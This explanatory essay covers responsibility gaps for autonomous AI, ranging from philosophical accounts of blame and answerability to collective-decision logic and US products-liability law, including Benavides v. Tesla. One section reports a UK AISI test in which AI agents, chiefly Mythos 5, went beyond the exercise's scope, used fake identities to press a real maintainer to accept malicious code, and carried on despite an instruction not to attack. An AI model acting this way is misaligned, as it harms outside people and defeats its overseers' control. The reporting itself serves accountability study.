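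Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Kiener holds that the driver is answerable, though some philosophers deny this because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgment. Kiener reasons that driving a lorry comes with an obligation to guard against hitting people, and this driver hit someone. The child's parents may demand that he explain what happened, and he owes them a reply even if he can only say that he did his best and failed.

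Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason someone fails to act on becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A father who had a reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The lorry driver cannot undo the death, but answering the parents is part of the next best thing. He would wrong them again if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but says it is not a conclusive argument.

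Kiener then applies the idea to a self-driving car. Carol designs its software to speed up when the road is clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. He thinks Carol and Dan are both answerable for all of it, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. Testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants may also be answerable. A small contribution can weaken someone's obligation to answer for the crash, but does not remove it.

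Holding everyone answerable is impractical, but picking out a few people is arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that a person can voluntarily take responsibility, which gives others permission to hold her answerable without treating her unfairly.

A critic could object that the pedestrian then has plenty of explanations but still nobody to blame. Kiener replies that a gap exists only if something necessary is missing. He thinks that once people have a fair and workable practice of answering for harms, blame is unnecessary unless the answers reveal that someone was at fault.

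Kiener is convincing about what the two firms owe the pedestrian, but his argument is weaker for people further removed from the accident. Most people would find it callous if the lorry driver ignored the child's parents, but few would say the same of a safety consultant who advised on a risk model three years earlier and never wrote to them. Someone who thinks a death calls for blame is also unlikely to change her mind because twenty people have explained that they did their best.

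Goetze starts from the opposite assumption, that perhaps nobody is to blame, and argues that computing professionals should still take responsibility for the systems they build. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, people expect more from the parents than from someone at the next table, even though the parents didn't do it. The parents should apologise, check that the cousin is unharmed and help clean up. Goetze attributes this to the parents being "morally entangled" with the child, because it is unclear where their agency ends and the child's begins.

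Developers are entangled with learning systems in a similar way. They choose the training data, set the rewards and decide when training is finished, so the system's behaviour partly reflects their intentions even when it surprises them. When the system does harm, they should apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation where possible and try to prevent it from happening again. By the same reasoning, they can take some credit when the system does good.

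Goetze holds that the duty is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity, which is why parents owe more for their children than citizens do for their country. This has the awkward implication that an engineer who works only for the salary might owe the pedestrian less than a devoted colleague does. Kiener avoids this result because his test depends on what people caused and what they had to guard against.

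### Would a gap do any harm?

Daniel Tigard denies that learning machines create a responsibility gap. His argument resembles the dilemma about care and carelessness. According to the summary in Danaher (2022), *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Tigard argues that if a machine's behaviour can be traced to a human, that person is responsible, and that the demand for a culprit is unfounded if the behaviour cannot be traced to anyone and the machine is not a fitting target of blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also concludes that autonomous AI causes no responsibility gap.

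Others think gaps may exist but are little cause for concern. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks people who worry about them to say more clearly when they occur and why they matter. He thinks it implausible that a machine's autonomy excuses a careless or malicious developer, so gaps could arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. This greatly weakens the fear that gaps would remove people's incentive to prevent harm, because people could still be blamed for carelessness.

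Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that nobody can consistently accept that responsibility gaps exist while being indifferent to them. He thinks a responsibility gap is like a calamity, which must bother someone, and unlike a hurricane, which may be no problem for anyone if it is far out at sea. Assigning responsibility is good because it helps prevent harm, he argues, so being unable to assign it must be bad.

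Königs anticipated this move. If "gap" means a problematic absence of responsibility, he would say that there are no gaps. He and Champagne could then agree on this definition and still disagree about whether anything is wrong when a careful firm's robot injures someone. Assigning responsibility is useful when it makes people more careful, but it is hard to see what it would achieve when they were already careful enough.

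Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, also accepts the gap but denies that it counts against using AI. According to Champagne, Demirtas compares AI to an arrow. A soldier who takes all reasonable precautions and shoots an arrow into a war zone is not responsible if it kills someone it shouldn't have. On this view, AI raises no new kind of concern about responsibility. Such gaps would also be inevitable, since no precaution makes arrows or robots perfectly safe. Demirtas adds that a gap does not mean that nobody can justly be punished, held accountable or required to make reparation. This claim is surely right for reparation, which does not require blame, but more doubtful for punishment, which is hard to justify for someone who is not responsible.

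Champagne rejects the arrow comparison because arrows do not make decisions. He prefers a comparison with a revolver from the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cartoon cowboys that choose their own direction. He asks whether it would be fair to hold a police officer responsible for where such a bullet went. That might be unfair, but the officer would be to blame for continuing to carry the revolver, which the film's hero throws away. Champagne similarly says that people should either not release truly autonomous robots or accept answerability for them beforehand. But he thinks only autonomy resembling free will creates a gap, and that nobody has yet built a robot with that kind of autonomy, so his argument has little bearing on the delivery robot.

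Danaher goes further than Königs and Demirtas, and welcomes some gaps. He argues from tragic choices, in which obligations conflict and every option leaves something morally important undone. A doctor might have time and equipment to save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. She can persuade herself that the choice is not really tragic, accept that it is and live with the distress, or leave it to somebody else. Leaving it to a colleague only moves the distress to the colleague, whereas a machine would feel none. But doctors get the full benefit of handing over the choice only if nobody then traces responsibility for it back to them, so people must accept a responsibility gap.

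Danaher considers Ezio Di Nucci's version of the objection that hospital managers who let a machine allocate funds are as responsible for the allocation as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice being delegated is fraught, and that it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice. If the machine does unexpected harm, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims.

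A more serious difficulty, which Danaher also discusses, is that people must state the trade-offs explicitly enough to put them into code before a machine can make such choices. A team that has written down how much a patient's age should count has already made part of the tragic choice for every later patient. In any case, the argument does not apply to the delivery robot, which had no tragic choice to make because it could have stayed in its lane.

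### What people mean by responsibility

Oimann and Tollon argue that much of this dispute is "old wine in new bottles". Before 1962, philosophers commonly assumed that whether someone *is* responsible settles whether others may *hold* her responsible, and that being responsible depends on capacities such as control. On a common reading, Peter Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment", published that year, reverses the order by claiming that people's practices of holding one another responsible, through reactions such as resentment, settle who is responsible.

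Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by the view they seem to take. Sparrow and Roff start from capacities and find a gap. Himmelreich, Steven Kraaijeveld and Danaher (in his earlier work on the retribution gap) also start from capacities but, on Oimann and Tollon's reading, do not conclude that there is a responsibility gap. Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from practices and find no gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from practices and finds a gap. This is not surprising, because someone who thinks practices settle who is responsible may see a new machine as a reason to adjust those practices.

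Both starting points face objections. Toddlers would not become blameworthy if most people began to blame them, so defenders of the practice view have to add that a reaction must be fitting. They also have to explain why robots are not responsible, given that people tend to blame them in psychological studies. Those who start from capacities can call these reactions mistaken, but they then have to explain why their own intuition that somebody must be to blame deserves more trust.

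This explains why Sparrow and Tigard can seem to talk past each other, but it explains less about the rest of the debate. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks make blame depend on moral agency, control and knowledge, much as Sparrow does, yet reach the opposite conclusion. They disagree with Sparrow mainly about whether an earlier choice gives a person enough control to be blameworthy for what a machine does later.

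### Slight fault and great harm

The dilemma works less well when someone was only slightly careless than when everyone was careful or someone was very careless. Suppose an engineer testing the delivery robot went home an hour early because the results looked fine, another hour of testing would have revealed the fault, and the pedestrian died. The engineer deserves a little blame for her slight carelessness, but that seems badly out of proportion to a death.

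Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention in a note that a gap could be a matter of degree, if less blame is available than the severity of the event calls for. Their dilemma does not rule this out, because finding someone to blame does not show that she deserves enough blame. They could reply that the severity of a harm does not affect how much blame is fitting. The engineer would then deserve the same mild reproach whether the robot killed someone or narrowly missed, and no blame would be lacking. Other philosophers think outcomes do matter, so that a driver who glances at her phone and kills a child deserves more blame than one who does the same and hits nobody. On that view the engineer deserves more blame because of the death, and it is again unclear that any blame is lacking.

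A partial gap appears when people use the harm to judge how much blame a death calls for, but use the engineer's fault to judge how much blame she deserves. This may be inconsistent, but both judgments are hard to give up. Few people would tell the pedestrian's family that the death called for a mild reproach, or treat the engineer as a killer for leaving work early. Da Silva calls this kind of mismatch between intuition and theory a gap.

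Such cases also arise without autonomous systems, for instance when a driver is briefly inattentive, but learning systems could make them more common. When a human courier rides into someone, the worst carelessness is often the courier's own, seconds before the collision. If a robot replaces the courier, the only remaining faults may be small ones that people made at their desks months earlier.

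## Responsibility spread over many people, organisations and machines

Minor lapses by several people can add up to a serious failure. Suppose five people at the delivery robot's developer each run a safety check that independently has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous fault. Together, the checks miss about 1% of such faults (0.4⁵). If one busy engineer skips her check because she trusts the other four to do theirs, and they do, the figure rises only to about 2.6%. But if all five skip their checks for the same reason, every fault gets through.

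The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. Sometimes the difficulty is only that investigators cannot find out who did what. Here a complete record would not help much, since it would show five people who each took what looked like a small risk. Each is probably more to blame than she thinks, because she could have guessed that her colleagues were busy too. But nothing that any one of them did seems as serious as the pedestrian's injuries.

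Da Silva notes that many of the prominent examples are large disasters. The philosopher Philip Pettit discusses one of them, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. The disaster killed 193 people, and the official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company.

### Whether AI adds anything new

Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap for AI reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible. Which one depends on what kind of agent an AI system is. An earlier extended abstract by Llorca Albareda (2024) distinguishes three views: the system might be a moral agent that can bear responsibility, a moral agent that cannot, or not a moral agent. If the system cannot bear responsibility, only the people behind it can,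 and there are usually many of them. If it can, Llorca Albareda thinks it should be understood as a responsible collective, like a company.

On this account, AI still makes a difference because large databases and the criteria used in training are new things for people to be responsible for, and because AI systems are numerous and widespread.

The reduction fits the delivery robot, which dozens of people worked on before it reached the pavement. It fits less well if a lone inventor records her own streets, trains a robot and sends it out herself. She may be no more able to predict its behaviour than the manufacturer of Matthias's lift was to predict the lift's. Any excuse she has comes from how the robot learned, not from the number of people involved. Even where the reduction fits, it does not close the gap, because philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the older problem either.

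### A committee that approves what its members reject

One proposed solution is to blame the organisation itself. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that groups can be agents, and an oddity of voting is central to their argument.

Suppose a three-member city committee must decide whether to allow the delivery robot. The robot must be safe enough, and city staff must be able to stop it remotely. The committee takes a majority vote on each criterion and approves the robot if it passes both. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the city adds a third criterion, adequate insurance.

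| | Safe? | Stoppable? | Own verdict on two criteria | Insured? | Own verdict on three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Approve | No | Reject |
| Beth | Yes | No | Reject | Yes | Reject |
| Carl | No | Yes | Reject | Yes | Reject |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Reject | Yes | Reject |

With two criteria, Beth and Carl would both reject the robot, but the committee approves it because each criterion passes by two votes to one. Amir agrees with the result. When three people vote on two criteria and both pass, at least one person must have voted for both, because any two majorities share a member. With three criteria, the committee can approve a robot that all three members would reject, each for a different reason.

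List and Pettit conclude that one cannot infer a group's decision from its members' opinions about that decision. If all three members had thought the robot unsafe, their final verdicts would have been the same as in the last column, but the committee would have rejected the robot. A group that wants to act consistently must therefore form its own judgments, and this makes it an agent in its own right. They hold that such an agent is fit to be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand the considerations on each side, and has control over what it does. According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, Pettit also worries that if groups could not be responsible, people could use them to escape blame.

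The philosopher David Copp reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. If a company does wrong and everyone in it has an excuse, he says, it is implausible that nobody is to blame, so the company itself must be a moral agent. The same reasoning would apply to a robot whose makers all had excuses, but their excuses are no reason to think the robot deserves blame. List and Pettit's conditions are a better basis for blaming groups, because a company can plausibly meet them and a delivery robot cannot.

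The vote also excuses the members less than it seems to. If the robot turns out to be unsafe, Amir and Beth misjudged its safety, and either could have changed the result by voting no. If they didn't read the test reports, they are to blame for that. All three also accepted a rule that can approve a robot none of them wants. If they were careful about all of this, it is hard to see what the committee did wrong either.

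If the committee as a body is to blame, it can answer the pedestrian's questions and change its rule, which no member could do alone. The money would come from the city, and so partly from taxpayers who had no say.

### Procedures that leave somebody responsible

Logicians have studied which decision procedures can leave nobody responsible. They often use a narrow definition, under which a person is responsible for a bad outcome if she could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, illustrate this with factories beside a river in which 15 kg of pollutant will kill the fish. If two factories have 10 kg each and both dump it, each could have saved the fish by not dumping, so both are responsible. If each has 20 kg and they decide at the same moment, neither could have been sure of saving the fish, so neither is responsible.

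Making people act in a known order can shrink this gap. If factory A goes first and doesn't dump, factory B knows that its own choice decides whether the fish live, and B is responsible if it dumps. If A dumps, the fish die whatever B does, and nobody is responsible for their deaths. But A is responsible for the gap, because by not dumping it could have ensured that someone would be responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. They prove that if *n* agents each act once in a known order, somebody is always responsible at some level no higher than *n*. In the example of the five safety checks, a manager who could have made one person answerable for the release but didn't would be in A's position.

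Having people decide in order does not always prevent a responsibility gap. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) points out that if both refuse clemency to an innocent prisoner, neither could have saved him alone. So a firm should not require two managers to agree to stop a release. If either can stop it alone, both are responsible for a bad release. This avoids a gap but produces what Jiang and Naumov call diffusion, in which several people are responsible and each can blame the others.

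Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved a more discouraging result for votes like the city committee's. They showed that a procedure with no gaps and no fragmentation must be a dictatorship, in which one person decides everything. Fragmentation occurs when different people are responsible for different aspects of an outcome, as Beth might be for the judgment about safety and Carl for the one about insurance. In other work, Naumov and Tao found that a milder arrangement, which they call an elected dictatorship, is enough to avoid gaps when everyone can see what has happened so far. In an elected dictatorship, however the process unfolds, at some step one person gets the power to settle the outcome either way, as a release manager with the final say does.

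Jiang and Naumov stress that these results cover only particular classes of procedure, and that many others avoid both gaps and diffusion. However, they prove that there is no efficient general way to check whether a procedure has gaps, even when everyone acts once in a fixed order.

The definition considers only whether someone could have prevented the harm, and blame requires more than that. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. The uncle could have prevented the collision by driving on, but the lorry driver could no longer stop, so the definition makes the uncle responsible and not the lorry driver. A court would also want to know why the lorry was so close. The definition also makes the customer who ordered dinner responsible for the pedestrian's injuries, because she could have prevented them by cooking instead.

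### Floridi, Nyholm and List on working with machines

Luciano Floridi, in *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), accepts that responsibility may reach this far. He starts from harms that result from many actions, each harmless or nearly so. He proposes treating every party that helped cause the harm as fully responsible by default, whatever it intended or knew, though a party can rebut this presumption. He borrows the idea of strict liability from law and back-propagation from network theory. Back-propagation, which developers use to train neural networks, works backwards from an error and corrects the connections that contributed to it. Floridi likewise aims to improve the whole network and is less interested in finding wrongdoers.

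Unlike back-propagation, which corrects each connection according to its effect on the error, Floridi's default makes everyone fully responsible. In the robot case, this covers the developer, the deployer, the customer and the people who labelled the street recordings. They could all explain their part, as on Kiener's account, but the pedestrian also needs to know whom to claim compensation from. Adding more parties does not formally reduce anyone's responsibility, but twenty fully responsible parties may each wait for another to act.

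Sven Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) gives a shorter list of responsible parties. He accepts that self-driving cars and military robots are agents of a limited kind, but argues that they pursue goals set by humans, under human supervision and authority. He therefore treats them as subordinate partners in a collaboration and looks for responsibility among the humans in charge. Responsibility falls largely on the driver if the driver has to watch the road, and largely on the manufacturer if it monitors and updates a car that drives itself.

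Under Nyholm's approach, responsibility for the delivery robot falls on the deployer, or on the developer if it keeps control of the software. Either can probably pay damages, and with so few candidates, responsibility is not diluted much. The approach works badly when supervision is only nominal. A remote operator watching sixty robots is in charge of all of them but could hardly have stopped one from veering, so it would be fairer to blame whoever assigned her that many.

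In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compares AI systems with companies because both are non-human, goal-directed agents. He tentatively argues that an AI system could be a responsible agent under certain conditions, as a company can, and could even have limited legal personhood. He recommends that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers liability to another party, or both.

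Today's delivery robots would need the transfer. The pedestrian would then know who pays, and liability would not be diluted, but she would not know who is to blame. The comparison with companies is also limited, because a company has directors whom a court can question and usually a bank account, while a robot has neither unless someone provides them.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

A similar question arose about real systems in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an AI agent acted against real people and organisations on the internet in ten of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source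 software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI set the task and chose the conditions. It deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which was common practice in such tests. It had no purpose-built live monitoring, and in some runs it misconfigured the instructions so that the agent wrongly believed there was no permitted solution. AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents overstepped even with the instructions they needed. It also says that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

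Anthropic, which trained the model, counts nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs as having gone beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published in October 2026. In AISI's own technical study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, released the same day, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run in simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. Even with 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 carried on in every sample. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still carried on in 3 of 25 samples.

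Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion helps to complete the task. They call their evidence indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. In a wider set of simulated tests, six of eight recent models, including some from other developers, sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. In Anthropic's own replays, the company's newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, compared with 83% for Mythos 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI cautions that newer models also seem more aware that someone is testing them, which could explain some of the improvement.

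By the logicians' definition, there is no gap here. AISI could have prevented all of it by closing the internet connection, and Anthropic could have prevented Mythos 5's part by refusing to supply the model without its filters. Nyholm's approach points to AISI, which set the goal and could stop the run. Floridi's would start with everyone who contributed, including the platform that hosted the project. List would ask whether AISI and Anthropic had agreed beforehand who would compensate the maintainer for any harm.

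AISI seems to have been at fault for being slow to reconsider open internet access, though perhaps only modestly, given how other testers worked. The delay left what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call a control gap. Outsiders cannot judge from the published evidence whether Anthropic was careless, because that depends on what it knew or should have known about the effects of its training.

AISI and Anthropic were also in much the same position as the engineers with their five checks. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions to stay away from real people. Anthropic supplied a model without its usual filters, which is sensible only if the tester can contain it. Each had some reason to rely on the other, and the maintainer ended up as the safeguard. AISI now takes a stricter view of its own role. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures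 in AISI's incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

Both bodies have answered for their part to a considerable extent. They published their findings, and AISI is giving the nonprofit evaluator METR access for an independent review. But two good reports would not have compensated someone who had lost money. The Record noted that the year's disclosures had raised questions about liability.

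### How courts divide the bill

Courts can order payment before anyone has worked out the exact shares of responsibility. Under joint and several liability, each defendant who is legally responsible for the same indivisible injury owes the victim the whole amount, although she can collect it only once. Suppose a court finds both firms liable for the pedestrian's $1 million and assigns 70% of the responsibility to the developer and 30% to the deployer. She can collect the full $1 million from the deployer, which can then claim $700,000 from the developer, a claim known as contribution. If the developer is bankrupt, the deployer bears the loss.

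The alternative is several liability, under which each defendant owes only its own share. If the developer is bankrupt, the pedestrian gets $300,000. Many American states have moved towards this rule. Arizona makes most defendants liable only for their own share, and Texas generally makes a defendant liable for the whole amount only if it bears more than half of the responsibility. In these states, spreading responsibility over more parties can reduce what a victim receives.

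Joint and several liability also changes who has to work out what each party did. The pedestrian needs to establish only that one solvent firm is liable. With $700,000 at stake, that firm then has a reason to find out what the other did. It is likely to have better lawyers than she does and may already hold some of the logs. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 requires courts to set a contribution that is just and equitable, having regard to each party's responsibility for the damage. If the malicious code had caused losses and a court had held both AISI and Anthropic liable, the court would have had to weigh an open internet connection against a training process, and Anthropic's records would have been important evidence.

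None of this makes anyone liable who was not liable already. If the claim is for negligence and both firms took reasonable care, neither is liable. Courts have sometimes helped victims who can prove carelessness but cannot prove whose carelessness hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show whose gun it came from, so the California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his, and held both liable when neither could. The decision would not help a pedestrian who suspects that only one of twenty suppliers was careless, because both hunters had been careless towards the victim.

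Firms can also divide the loss in advance through an indemnity, a contract in which one party promises to cover another's losses. The developer might promise to reimburse the deployer for any collision its software causes, or a developer with more bargaining power might make the deployer cover everything. This resembles the transfer of liability that List recommends, but an ordinary indemnity binds only the firms that signed it and does not change the pedestrian's claim. If the developer has no money, its promise is worthless and the deployer still owes the pedestrian the full $1 million.

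## Products liability: when the system itself is defective

Products liability lets the pedestrian recover damages even if both firms took reasonable care. She has to prove that the robot was defective, whatever anyone at either firm knew or intended. In Florida, a claimant must show that a manufacturer's product was defective or unreasonably dangerous and that this caused her injury, according to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025).

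Products liability is the law's best answer to Matthias, at least on compensation. A developer that sells a robot with a cracked axle generally owes compensation for injuries the defect causes, even if it inspected the axle carefully. Bystanders can sue too, so the pedestrian doesn't need to have bought the robot.

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, because manufacturers aren't liable for every injury their products cause. This is easy with a cracked axle but harder with a trained model, because the court has to decide what counts as a defect in something nobody wrote line by line.

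### Three kinds of defect

Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which the American Law Institute published in 1998, distinguishes three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and the product is not reasonably safe without that design. It is also defective if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced or avoided those risks, and the product is not reasonably safe without them. States follow the Restatement to different degrees.

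The robot would have a manufacturing defect if a worker had mounted its camera crookedly, or if its copy of the software had become corrupted. If the robot left the factory identical to the others of its model, the pedestrian would probably have to argue that the design was defective.

The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* tried to avoid this. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit and took the car to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road and a parked SUV, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. It hit the SUV, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

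Among other claims, the plaintiffs suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to leave the question open because experts had not settled it. She called the argument "specious". She held that a manufacturing defect is an error in making a particular item, and that nothing suggested McGee's Autopilot differed from the one Tesla meant to build.

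A robot that hits people does not have a manufacturing defect merely because its developer did not intend this. By that reasoning every design failure would be a manufacturing defect, since no engineer intends a bridge to fall. The claim is more plausible if the training data fell short of the developer's specification. Suppose the developer allowed at most one wrong label per 1,000 street recordings, and a supplier delivered a set with one in 20. The resulting model would differ from the planned one, much as a contaminated batch of medicine differs from its formula. A court that followed Bloom might still reject the claim, because every robot in the product line would have the same fault.

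A failure-to-warn claim is awkward for the pedestrian because she never saw the manual. She could argue that the developer should have warned the delivery firm, for example that the robot loses track of its position in front of mirrored shopfronts. Florida courts let bystanders sue over warnings that a manufacturer owed to someone else. But the developer cannot warn of a risk it could not foresee, and a warning helps only if the delivery firm could have acted on it.

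In *Benavides*, the on-screen messages told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention that they might otherwise kill someone, so Bloom regarded them as instructions, not warnings. The owner's manual did mention injury and death, but McGee had not read it. Ordinarily that would have defeated the claim. Because the plaintiffs had evidence that the electronic manual was hard to access, Bloom left the question to the jury. Matthias assumed that a maker passes control to the operator by issuing a proper manual. Under this ruling, the maker may also have to show that an ordinary operator would find it.

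### Safer designs for a trained model

Florida accepts two tests for defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. The pedestrian has a strong case under this test, since hardly anyone expects a delivery robot to swerve into them on a clear pavement.

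It can be unclear what people expect of newer products, and the manufacturer influences those expectations. McGee knew that he had to watch the road, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Before he bought the car, Tesla had claimed in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was only there for legal reasons. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that ordinary drivers in 2019 knew they had to supervise such systems and did not expect the car to take over from someone who was steering and accelerating.

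The risk-utility test is close to the Restatement's definition. The claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk and show that leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The court still considers much of what it would in deciding whether the developer took reasonable care, but it judges the design rather than anyone's conduct.

As a reasonable alternative design, the pedestrian might propose training the robot on other data, such as more recordings of mirrored shopfronts. To prove that this would have worked, her experts would probably need to retrain the model, test it, and check that it had not become worse at something else. More testing might have revealed the fault, but someone would still have had to fix it, so testing is not really an alternative design.

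Limits on what the robot can do are much easier to defend in court. If its top speed were 4 km/h instead of 6, it would hit people with 56% less energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. Journeys at full speed would take 50% longer, and a jury could weigh that delay without understanding neural networks. The developer could also have fitted a brake that works independently of the trained model and stops the robot whenever a simple sensor detects someone nearby.

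Even a brake involves a trade-off. Suppose the fleet injures five pedestrians a year, at an average cost of $100,000 each, and the brake would prevent three of those injuries but cost $200,000 a year. Leaving it out looks unreasonable, since the three injuries would cost $300,000. But if false alarms made robots stop suddenly on crossings and caused two other injuries a year, the total cost of the brake would rise to $400,000, and the developer would have been right to leave it out.

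The plaintiffs in *Benavides* also focused on safeguards around the learned system. They proposed preventing Autopilot from working on unsuitable roads, using a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braking automatically for hazards outside the lane. In three months, McGee's car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, and he had often restored Autopilot by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. One of the plaintiffs' experts suggested locking drivers like him out for a week.

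The Chamber objects that these technologies were not standard in 2019, and that broader automatic braking might have made cars stop for phantom hazards and be hit from behind. Florida law requires courts to judge a design by the state of the art at the time of manufacture. But the plaintiffs had evidence that Cadillac already restricted its system to suitable roads, and that US accident investigators had recommended such limits in 2017. A feature can be feasible before it is standard, so the Chamber's objection about industry practice seems weaker than its objection about phantom braking.

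### Rare errors and malfunctions

Suppose that bicycle couriers injure four pedestrians in every million trips, and robots injure one. The developer could fairly claim that its robots make the streets safer, but under the risk-utility test the court mainly compares the robot with a better-designed robot. If a cheap change to the training data would have halved the robot's injury rate, the design may be defective even though it injures a quarter as many people per trip as couriers do. If nobody knew how to improve it at a reasonable cost, the design is probably not defective, and the injured pedestrians bear the loss.

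Simpson and Müller reached much the same conclusion about blame, but it is less satisfying as a rule about payment. The pedestrian can recover damages if the robot veers because of a cracked axle, however rare such cracks are, but she may get nothing if it veers because its model misclassified a reflection. In both cases she has the same injuries and was equally unable to protect herself. Strict liability for manufacturing defects already makes firms pay for rare failures that care did not prevent, and it is not obvious why a rare failure of a trained model should be different.

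Section 3 of the Restatement can help the pedestrian when she cannot say what went wrong. It allows a court to infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not solely the result of other causes. For example, someone whose new kettle explodes on first use does not have to identify the faulty part. The pedestrian could argue that a robot without a defect doesn't swerve across an empty pavement, but she would also need evidence against other explanations, such as poor maintenance or a kick from a passer-by.

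The inference is weaker if sound robots sometimes swerve too. Suppose one robot in 100 leaves the factory with a faulty sensor, and a faulty robot is 100 times as likely to swerve as a sound one. The chance that a robot that swerved was faulty is then 1/(1 + 0.99), or about 50%. If a faulty robot is only 20 times as likely to swerve, the chance falls to about 17%. A court that more readily accepts that learning systems make occasional mistakes therefore has less reason to infer a defect from a mistake.

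### The verdict against Tesla

In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides* found for the plaintiffs. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury held Tesla 33% responsible, leaving 67% for McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives a total of $329 million, which includes McGee's share. The plaintiffs had sued McGee separately and settled that case before the trial, according to Fortune (2025).

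The verdict is good evidence that a developer can be held liable even when a human was obviously at fault. McGee admitted that he had not been looking, and Tesla argued that he was the sole cause of the crash. Bloom had ruled before the trial that an injury can have several legal causes, and that a jury could find that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent. But because McGee was careless, the case does not show what happens when everyone was careful. The plaintiffs also did not have to explain what Autopilot had learned, since they could point to safeguards that Tesla had left out.

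Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so a defect alone was not enough for that part of the award, and the jury had to judge how badly Tesla had behaved.

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of all three states have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

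The size of the punitive award depends largely on which compensation figure the court compares it with. The award is about 4.7 times what Tesla owes in compensation but only about 1.6 times the full $129 million. Tesla (2025) argues that only its own share counts. If the court agrees and applies a limit of three times that share, the award will fall by about $72 million. Tesla also argues that it should owe no punitive damages.

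### The European directive

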